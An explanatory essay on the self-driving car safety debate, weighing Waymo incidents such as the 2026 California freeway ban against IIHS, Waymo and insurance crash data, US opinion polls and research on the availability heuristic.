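# Anecdotes, Vivid Incidents and Motivated Reasoning in the Debate over Self-Driving Cars

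## What is the argument about, and what does the public think of self-driving cars?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. People in a growing number of American cities can hail a self-driving taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. People disagree about whether these cars are safe, with critics usually pointing to particular incidents and supporters to crash statistics.

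On 5 November 2026, three robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's published figures, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, show that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

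Both statements are true. A fleet can injure few people and still handle road closures badly. The statements also concern different roads, since Waymo's human crash rates cover surface streets and exclude freeways. We can therefore infer little about how the cars behave at a freeway closure from the 82% figure, or about how they behave in town from the closure.

Each side nevertheless tends to treat its own statement as decisive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers and equipment. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. That reply would not satisfy someone who reasons as the department did, because a car that does not recognise a closed road may eventually encounter a worker on one. Critics can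 add that cars in one fleet run on much the same software, so the others would probably repeat one car's mistake. Three cars entering the same closure is consistent with that. A low average does little to answer the worry, because it comes mostly from ordinary miles.

Supporters start from the harm done by human drivers. In July 2026 the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, responded to a favourable study of Waymo by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its head, Jonathan Adkins, contrasted the demand for flawless machines with a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He asked that self-driving cars be judged by millions of miles of data instead of "a single viral video". On this view, one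 incident doesn't show how likely the next one is. Any fleet that drives enough will produce embarrassing footage, even if it is much safer than the traffic around it.

Some critics also contest the statistics. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) objected that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

### Anecdotes, data and rates

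An *anecdote* is a report of one or a few cases that were not sampled in a way that would make them representative. An anecdote can be true. A video that circulated in November 2026, of a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, is an anecdote even if the footage is clear. *Testimony* is what someone tells others they saw or experienced, such as a passenger's account of a frightening ride.

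*Systematic data* are cases collected by a fixed rule over a known population, so that researchers can compute rates. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. For cars this usually means miles driven, and it is the denominator of the crash rate. The *human benchmark* is the crash rate of the human drivers with whom a researcher compares a self-driving fleet.

Comparisons of crash counts need to account for the number of miles driven. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in its first year and has 20 injury crashes. The next year it drives 40 million miles and has 40. A newspaper could truthfully report that crashes doubled, but the rate fell from 2 crashes per million miles to 1, so each mile these cars drive poses half the risk to people who share the road with them.

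Waymo's actual growth is fast enough for this to matter. Waymo (2026) reported on its blog that it had logged more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. By the end of June the figure was 271.3 million, so close to a fifth of its total came from the latest three months. With growth like that, the number of crashes and strange incidents would increase even if the cars got no worse, and quite possibly even if they got better.

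The *base rate* is how common an event is in the relevant population, before we know anything about the particular case. People judge it poorly by intuition when the population is large. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If a blunder happened on one ride in 100,000, a passenger who rode twice a day would expect to wait well over a century to see it, but the state would have three or four cases every week, enough for a steady supply of clips on social media.

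### Driver assistance and driverless operation

"Self-driving" covers products that have little in common as far as safety is concerned. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5, which the AAA Foundation (2026) summarises in plain terms:

| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help | Drive |
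| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Stay in control at all times |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed | Stay in control at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving for a time | Take over when prompted |
| 4 | Does all the driving under some conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere, at any time | Nothing |

The public argument is mostly about Levels 2 and 4. Level 2 is *driver assistance*, which a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2. Level 4 is *driverless operation*, with no human driver in the vehicle, as in Waymo's taxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

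Driver assistance and driverless taxis fail in different ways. Driver assistance relies on the human driver for safety, but IIHS says that drivers lose attention because supervising a machine is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. When a car on Autopilot hits something, an explanation has to cover both why the software erred and why the driver did not catch the error. A driverless taxi has no driver on board to catch errors, so its software has to cope alone, though only on the roads and in the conditions for which its operator has cleared it.

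A critic who cites a fatal Autopilot crash against Waymo is using evidence about a supervised system to judge an unsupervised one. An enthusiast who cites Waymo's injury rate to defend Autopilot makes the same mistake in reverse, perhaps with worse consequences, since a driver who believes the argument may stop watching the road. *Rise of the machines*, the study by Eric Teoh and colleagues behind the IIHS announcement, explicitly limits its findings to the Level 4 vehicles it examined in driverless operation.

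Even one company's record can include both driverless and human-supervised driving. The IIHS researchers judged 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 serious enough for a police report. Of these, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 with a human supervising. Dividing all 89 by the driverless miles alone gives a crash rate more than a third too high.

### Who runs driverless services at the end of 2026

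In the United States, the argument is mainly about Waymo. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was operating in 15 cities in November 2026, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Counts vary with how the boundaries are drawn. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway driving before Waymo paused it in November. The cars still run on surface streets.

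Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor). The fleet is concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg's estimates put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver and San Antonio (relayed in September by Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Most Americans are therefore forming a view of cars they seldom or never see.

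Waymo's competitors are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and has started driving in Los Angeles, where rides are at first for staff, family and friends, according to TrustList's *Zoox robotaxis start driving in Los Angeles, beginning in Santa Monica* (2026). *Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) puts the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 34, but this is a rough figure from a minor technology site. Chinese operators have a stronger presence outside the United States, and *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally* (Scott, 2026) describes their competition with Waymo as intensifying.

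American companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. So claims that self-driving cars crash less than human drivers are, in practice, about Waymo's cars.

### What the polls find

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 93% said they had never ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Most (71%) said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, including 43% who said "not at all". Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable. This share was 40% among people who had ridden in one and 5% among those who had not, though people already comfortable with the idea were presumably more likely to take a ride.

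Respondents may not all have the same kind of car in mind. In a Gallup poll of 1–16 October 2025, 10% said they had ridden in a driverless car, twice Pew's figure from four months later. Ridership was growing over that period, so the later figure should have been higher. Some people may be counting trips in cars with driver assistance, but neither poll can confirm this.

Between 2018 and 2025, Americans became more likely to expect driverless cars soon but less likely to think they would make the roads safest, according to Gallup polling that James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. The share who expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years rose from 19% to 31%. When Gallup asked which mix of vehicles would make American roads safest, the share answering "all driverless" fell from 18% to 13%, and the combined share for "all" and "mostly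 driverless" fell from 28% to 19%. The share choosing all or mostly human-operated cars rose from 47% to 58%.

In a survey of 1,002 adults by the polling company YouGov on 29 August 2025, 74% said they trusted driverless taxis not very much or not at all. If price and convenience were equal, 78% would take a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a longer survey of 1,112 adult citizens on 1–5 May 2026, found that 65% thought a car with an average person driving was currently safer to ride in, while 7% thought a driverless car was. When respondents compared a driverless car with one they drove themselves, 72% thought the car they drove was safer and 8% thought the driverless car was.

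Several of the May questions repeat ones that YouGov put to 1,110 citizens between 27 November and 3 December 2024:

| Share of US adult citizens who... | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| are very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars | 35% | 32% |
| are very or somewhat worried about their use | 70% | 69% |
| would feel unsafe as a passenger in one | 65% | 61% |
| would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with them | 66% | 62% |
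| support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 32% | 31% |
| oppose them there | 54% | 51% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about four points, so none of these changes is large enough to rely on. Opinion had become more favorable between September 2023 and late 2024, but it did not clearly change over the next year and a half, while Waymo kept expanding.

In May 2026, 38% of the same respondents said driverless cars were safer than five years earlier, and 22% said they were less safe. Job losses were named as a disadvantage of driverless taxis by 59%, the same share that named technical malfunctions. Nationally, enthusiasm differed little by party, at 31% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, but it differed more by region, from 25% in the Northeast to 39% in the West. All of these national surveys were conducted before the freeway ban of November 2026, so they do not measure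 the public's reaction to it.

Opinion looks different in San Francisco. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters that the *San Francisco Chronicle* published in 2026, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The article, which Mass Transit also carried, describes a split along ideological lines. Among moderates, 54% were in favour, 10% were against and 35% had mixed feelings. Among self-identified progressives, the figures were 25%, 30% and 43%.

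The *Chronicle* asked a different question from the national pollsters and offered a middle answer that many people chose, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, San Franciscans are clearly more supportive than Americans as a whole. Supporters in the city outnumber opponents by more than two to one, whereas Americans oppose driverless taxis in their own towns by 51% to 31%. Even the city's progressives are more evenly divided than the country is.

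## What do the crash data show, and how far can they be trusted?

Waymo's crash record on city streets suggests that its driverless cars are safer than an average human driver, although most Americans think the human is safer than a driverless car. The size of the difference depends on how researchers make the comparison.

Reported crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers can't be compared directly because the reporting rules differ. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 almost any physical contact counted. Human crashes usually enter the statistics only if the police file a report. Between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers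 in the same urban areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is nearly twice as high, which appears to support the public's view, but most of the 372 incidents were bumps and scrapes that few human drivers would report.

### How IIHS made the comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, the July 2026 IIHS study, Eric Teoh, David Kidd and Luke Riexinger tried to remove that difference. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several versions of a report, and sometimes two companies report the same crash, as General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise did. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents.

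The researchers then dropped 239 of these, about a quarter. The automation was not engaged in 107, 88 did not happen on a public road, and 76 were not really crashes (a parking gate arm coming down on a car, for example). Some incidents fell into more than one group. The researchers also dropped two more because their narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

In the last step, the researchers read the company's narrative of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They always counted a deployed airbag, but generally not a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, which came to 22% of the total.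 Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

For the human benchmark they took police-reported crashes from California, Arizona and Texas and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. The two rates are:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crash involvements ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

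Waymo's crash rate is 68% lower than the human rate. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the number of crashes, runs from 60% to 75% lower.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
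| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on only two crashes. Waymo drove 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's crash rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

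Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did, but this has little effect on the comparison. At each city's human crash rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes over the miles Waymo drove, so Waymo's 64 crashes are a 67% reduction.

The coding of the narratives is easier to dispute. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if it had 203 police-reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139. A reasonable person would then have called the police about 55% of the incidents, not the 17% the researchers judged. An error that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible, and there are two reasons to suspect it.

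IIHS describes its count as conservative, partly because the federal reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes it coded as reportable. But they also mention it in 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the 577 crashes it coded as not reportable. Together these percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, which is more than the 159 that IIHS counted. (Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 180 may be too high.)

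An independent check also produced a higher count. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar written standard to the federal narratives. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. Increasing Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which puts its rate 61% below the human rate. Of 241 crashes with an injury recorded on the federal form, the model classed 18 as not reportable because the company's narrative didn't mention the injury. Even careful readers of the narratives will therefore tend to undercount reportable crashes, though apparently not by enough to change the conclusion.

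### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers avoid most of this coding by focusing on outcomes that appear in both kinds of record, such as injuries and airbag deployments. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo's public dashboard uses an extended version of it.

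The human crash rates come from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. An adjustment raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. The extended version also gives more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

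They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A collision between a Waymo car and someone else's car adds one crash to Waymo's record, but Waymo's crash rate includes only its own car's miles, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. A critic who used 1.9 would make Waymo look about 75% worse than it is.

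Waymo gives these results for 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

| Crash outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo vehicles were in about 182 crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 1,023, so chance can explain very little of the difference. They were in about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. That difference is also large, but a few misclassified cases would noticeably change the percentage. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time.

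The estimates have been fairly stable as the fleet has grown, which suggests the early results were not just luck. By Jang's summary, the study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that a follow-up at 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Austin now has 21 million miles, up from the half a million available to IIHS, and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

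The improvement differs a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most of those collisions, the other driver seems to have hit the Waymo. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

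A car can cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly, and Understanding AI found a couple of cases that may have involved braking for something that was not there. If this were common, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit human-driven ones. In the IIHS data they did so 40% less often per mile, although with only 13 such crashes the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's own count, which includes more front-to-rear injury crashes, also suggests a lower rate.

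### The insurance claims

In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues compared insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone's reading of a crash narrative or on whether the police came. They counted liability claims, which people make when they hold the other party responsible for damage or injury. The comparison therefore takes fault into account, unlike the IIHS study and Waymo's dashboard.

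Waymo reports that a study of 25.3 million miles, which followed an earlier one of 3.8 million, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for its cars than for human drivers overall. Critics can reasonably say that a new fleet with modern safety equipment should beat the average car, so the researchers also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were then 86% and 90%. These percentages imply that bodily-injury claims were about 20% less frequent for the newer human-driven cars than for all human drivers, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

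### Can the company's numbers be trusted?

Waymo's researchers wrote the Kusano papers, and Waymo collaborated on the Swiss Re work. Peer reviewers have examined the published papers, and Waymo offers its data for download, but reviewers can't check crashes that nobody reported.

The IIHS study is more independent, since insurers fund the institute and its researchers did their own coding and benchmark. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash narratives. The institute also has ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd co-wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

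For overstated mileage to explain the whole difference IIHS found, Waymo would have had to drive 16 million miles and report 50 million. Hiding crashes would be illegal, and hard to do on the necessary scale, because most crashes involve another driver who can go to the police, an insurer or a newspaper. But companies do sometimes leave things out. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after the company failed to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian. There is therefore more reason to doubt how a company describes a crash than whether it reported the crash at all.

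### Unreported crashes and empty cars

Unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are, so leaving them out makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The dispute is about how large the correction should be. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% underreporting figure is a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The comparison of airbag crashes uses no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction.

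Counting every tow as a serious crash would exaggerate the harm that self-driving cars do, because operators retrieve any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal data, Jang found 791 crashes after which only the self-driving car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

Empty cars distort the injury figures in Waymo's favour. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a car with nobody inside. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. Across operators, Jang found that injuries occurred in 66% of human crashes and 28% of driverless ones, but in 44% of driverless crashes when the car was occupied. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone.

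Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag point is persuasive because airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. The IIHS result of 68% also includes crashes with no injuries. So empty cars probably inflate the injury reduction somewhat but can't explain the lower crash rate.

Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty between passengers. IIHS notes that the benefit to the public could shrink or even reverse if they add enough miles. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. For all crashes, where the IIHS reduction is smaller, the figure is about three miles.

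### Which roads, and which human drivers?

Like Waymo's figures, the IIHS study leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The cities also have little or no snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

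Waymo's comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car. According to Understanding AI, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways entered US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 after a routing error and stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, this crash would not count even if the comparison included freeways. Police data similarly leave out vehicles that cause others to crash but don't appear to be involved. But stopping in bad places is one of Waymo's main weaknesses, so the rule may hide more of the harm its cars do than of the harm human drivers do.

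The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS data give 1.28. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense areas where its cars drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly agree without that correction.

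Waymo's approach seems closer to the right comparison, because driving downtown is different from driving in a suburb. But its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. If we reject both of Waymo's corrections and apply the IIHS human injury rates, city by city, to its latest mileage in the four cities, Waymo's injury-crash rate is still about 54% lower than the human rate. This test is harsh on Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people would often not report to the police.

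Critics also object that the benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS accepts that comparing Waymo with how people actually drive is different from comparing it with how well a person could drive. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober and attentive drivers, so nobody can compute their crash rate directly. To match Waymo's rate, which is 82% below the average, they would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. A later section discusses whether beating the average is good enough.

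Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service. Waymo says no public data would allow that comparison across a wide range of outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an early comparison by Chen and Shladover (2024) of Waymo and Cruise with Uber drivers in San Francisco.

### The other operators

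The evidence about other companies is much more limited. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 41 of them involving driverless cars, and 10 for Zoox, but it could not compute crash rates because it lacked mileage data for both companies. It judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. These percentages don't show which fleet crashed more often per mile.

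Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost all the important information in its federal crash reports, including the narratives. In China, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, says that Chinese censors remove posts about problems with the cars. A company with a good record also has more reason to publish its mileage than a company with a bad one, so it would be a mistake to assume that companies that disclose little do about as well as Waymo.

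### How many miles does it take to learn about deaths?

The crash data are least informative about deaths, the outcome people fear most, because fatal crashes are rare per mile. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. They used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

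Suppose a fleet has a death rate of r per mile and drives n miles. If deaths occur independently of each other, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.09 per 100 million, a fleet with no deaths must drive so far that a fleet at exactly that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of the same clean record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3.0. The distance is then

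n = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

The fleet has to drive far enough that average human drivers would have caused about three deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June and was adding more than 4 million a week, so it would have passed that distance in early July.

It did not get there with a clean record, however. At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars:

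- On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco, with another car behind it, when the crash occurred. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle, and says it was not Waymo's fault.
- In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo turned into a parking lot, according to Understanding AI's review of crash reports. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.
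- In August 2026 another vehicle struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, as reported by Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018 does not belong on this list, because that car had a human supervisor.

Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet needs, which also depends on the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and covers all American roads. The IIHS data on human drivers allow a closer comparison. They include 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

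| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Two of the three known fatal crashes happened before the end of June 2026. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were the same, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This is some evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, but it is fragile. If one fatal crash were missing from the list, the count would be three, and the chance of three or fewer is 15%. In an earlier version of its safety page, with data to December 2025, Waymo said it had not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

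Other people seem to have started all three crashes, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault in fatal crashes. Removing such cases from Waymo's record would be fair only if they were also removed from the human record, which would require judging fault in thousands of crashes.

The RAND calculation also assumes that deaths are independent and occur at a constant rate. Both assumptions are doubtful for a fleet whose cars share software that the company keeps changing. In April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly. Its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of safe miles before a failure like that, and its earlier crash rate would have been little help in predicting it.

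## Why can one vivid case outweigh a statistic?

Many of the Americans who think human drivers are safer than driverless cars have probably never seen the crash data. Psychologists have also argued since the 1970s that a striking case can sway people more than it should, even when they are shown the statistics. They have proposed several explanations, and some have held up much better than others.

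### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The best-known explanation is the *availability heuristic*. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This usually works because common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to remember.

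In one experiment, students listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Students who wrote down the names they could remember recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Other students judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

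The two groups of names were almost equal in size, so the students had little besides fame to guide them. The experiment shows that fame can sway a close judgement, but not that it could hide a difference as large as the one between Waymo's injury-crash rate and that of human drivers.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but people find it easier to think of words by their first letter. 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third.

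That result is weaker than its fame suggests, because the researchers took their five consonants from the only eight that are more common in third place than in first. Someone who assumed that consonants are usually more common in first place would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested two precise versions of the availability explanation against rivals. The data best fit a rival explanation, that people keep rough track of how often each letter occurs in each position and then guess too close to the average.

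FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the letter experiment, by the Many Labs 3 project in 2016, and counts it as successful. But the bias almost disappeared on the original measure, with 52% of 3,088 participants favouring first place, compared with 69% in 1973. It was clearer when participants estimated how many times more often the letters came first.

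People can also judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of two or of eight could be formed from a group of ten. The answer is 45 for both, since each choice of two members leaves a different group of eight. But participants thought there were more committees of two, because small committees are easier to picture. Judging this way could matter for a new technology, because people who can't recall any accidents can still imagine them.

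The names experiment is closer to how people learn about crashes, since they see examples first and later judge from what they remember. Suppose the news covered half of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, and one in a hundred of the 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same miles. A reader with a perfect memory would know of 91 Waymo crashes and 10 human crashes, and might mistakenly treat these as a fair sample and conclude that Waymo is nine times as dangerous.

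### The examples, or the ease of recalling them?

When people judge how dangerous self-driving cars are, they might rely on the crashes they recall or on how easily they recall them. If a critic has to list twelve driverless crashes, the examples should make the cars seem more dangerous. But if the critic gets stuck after five, the difficulty might make such crashes seem rare.

To separate the two, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues asked 40 students to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively, or unassertively (*Ease of Retrieval as Information*, 1990). Pretests had shown that six was easy and twelve was hard. The students then answered questions about how assertive they were, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

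| Number of examples | Score after recalling assertive behaviour | Score after recalling unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Twelve | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who came up with twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than those who came up with six. This pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment, with 158 students, found a smaller effect that reached it.

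Hundreds of studies then used the same method. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many of them and still found a moderate effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that the correction was inadequate. Seven data points, each with fewer than ten participants, strongly influenced the estimate, and giving larger samples more weight reduced it to about zero. In a new analysis of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant. About 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran, judging by how many of the 128 only just reached significance.

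Larger replications support the sceptics. Replication Index describes a repeat of the assertiveness study that found no effect among 1,323 people from a nationally representative sample. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki et al., 2021), with 661 participants, also failed to reproduce the original result. In three of its four experiments, the manipulation changed how difficult the task felt but had no detectable effect on people's confidence or their ratings of assertiveness.

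So the feeling of ease probably matters much less than psychologists once thought, at least when people judge something they know as well as their own character. The remaining explanation is that people judge from the examples they recall. Schwarz and colleagues mention the objection that this would make the availability heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind. Even if it is trivial as psychology, it matters for public debate, because what comes to mind about driverless cars depends heavily on which incidents people have heard about.

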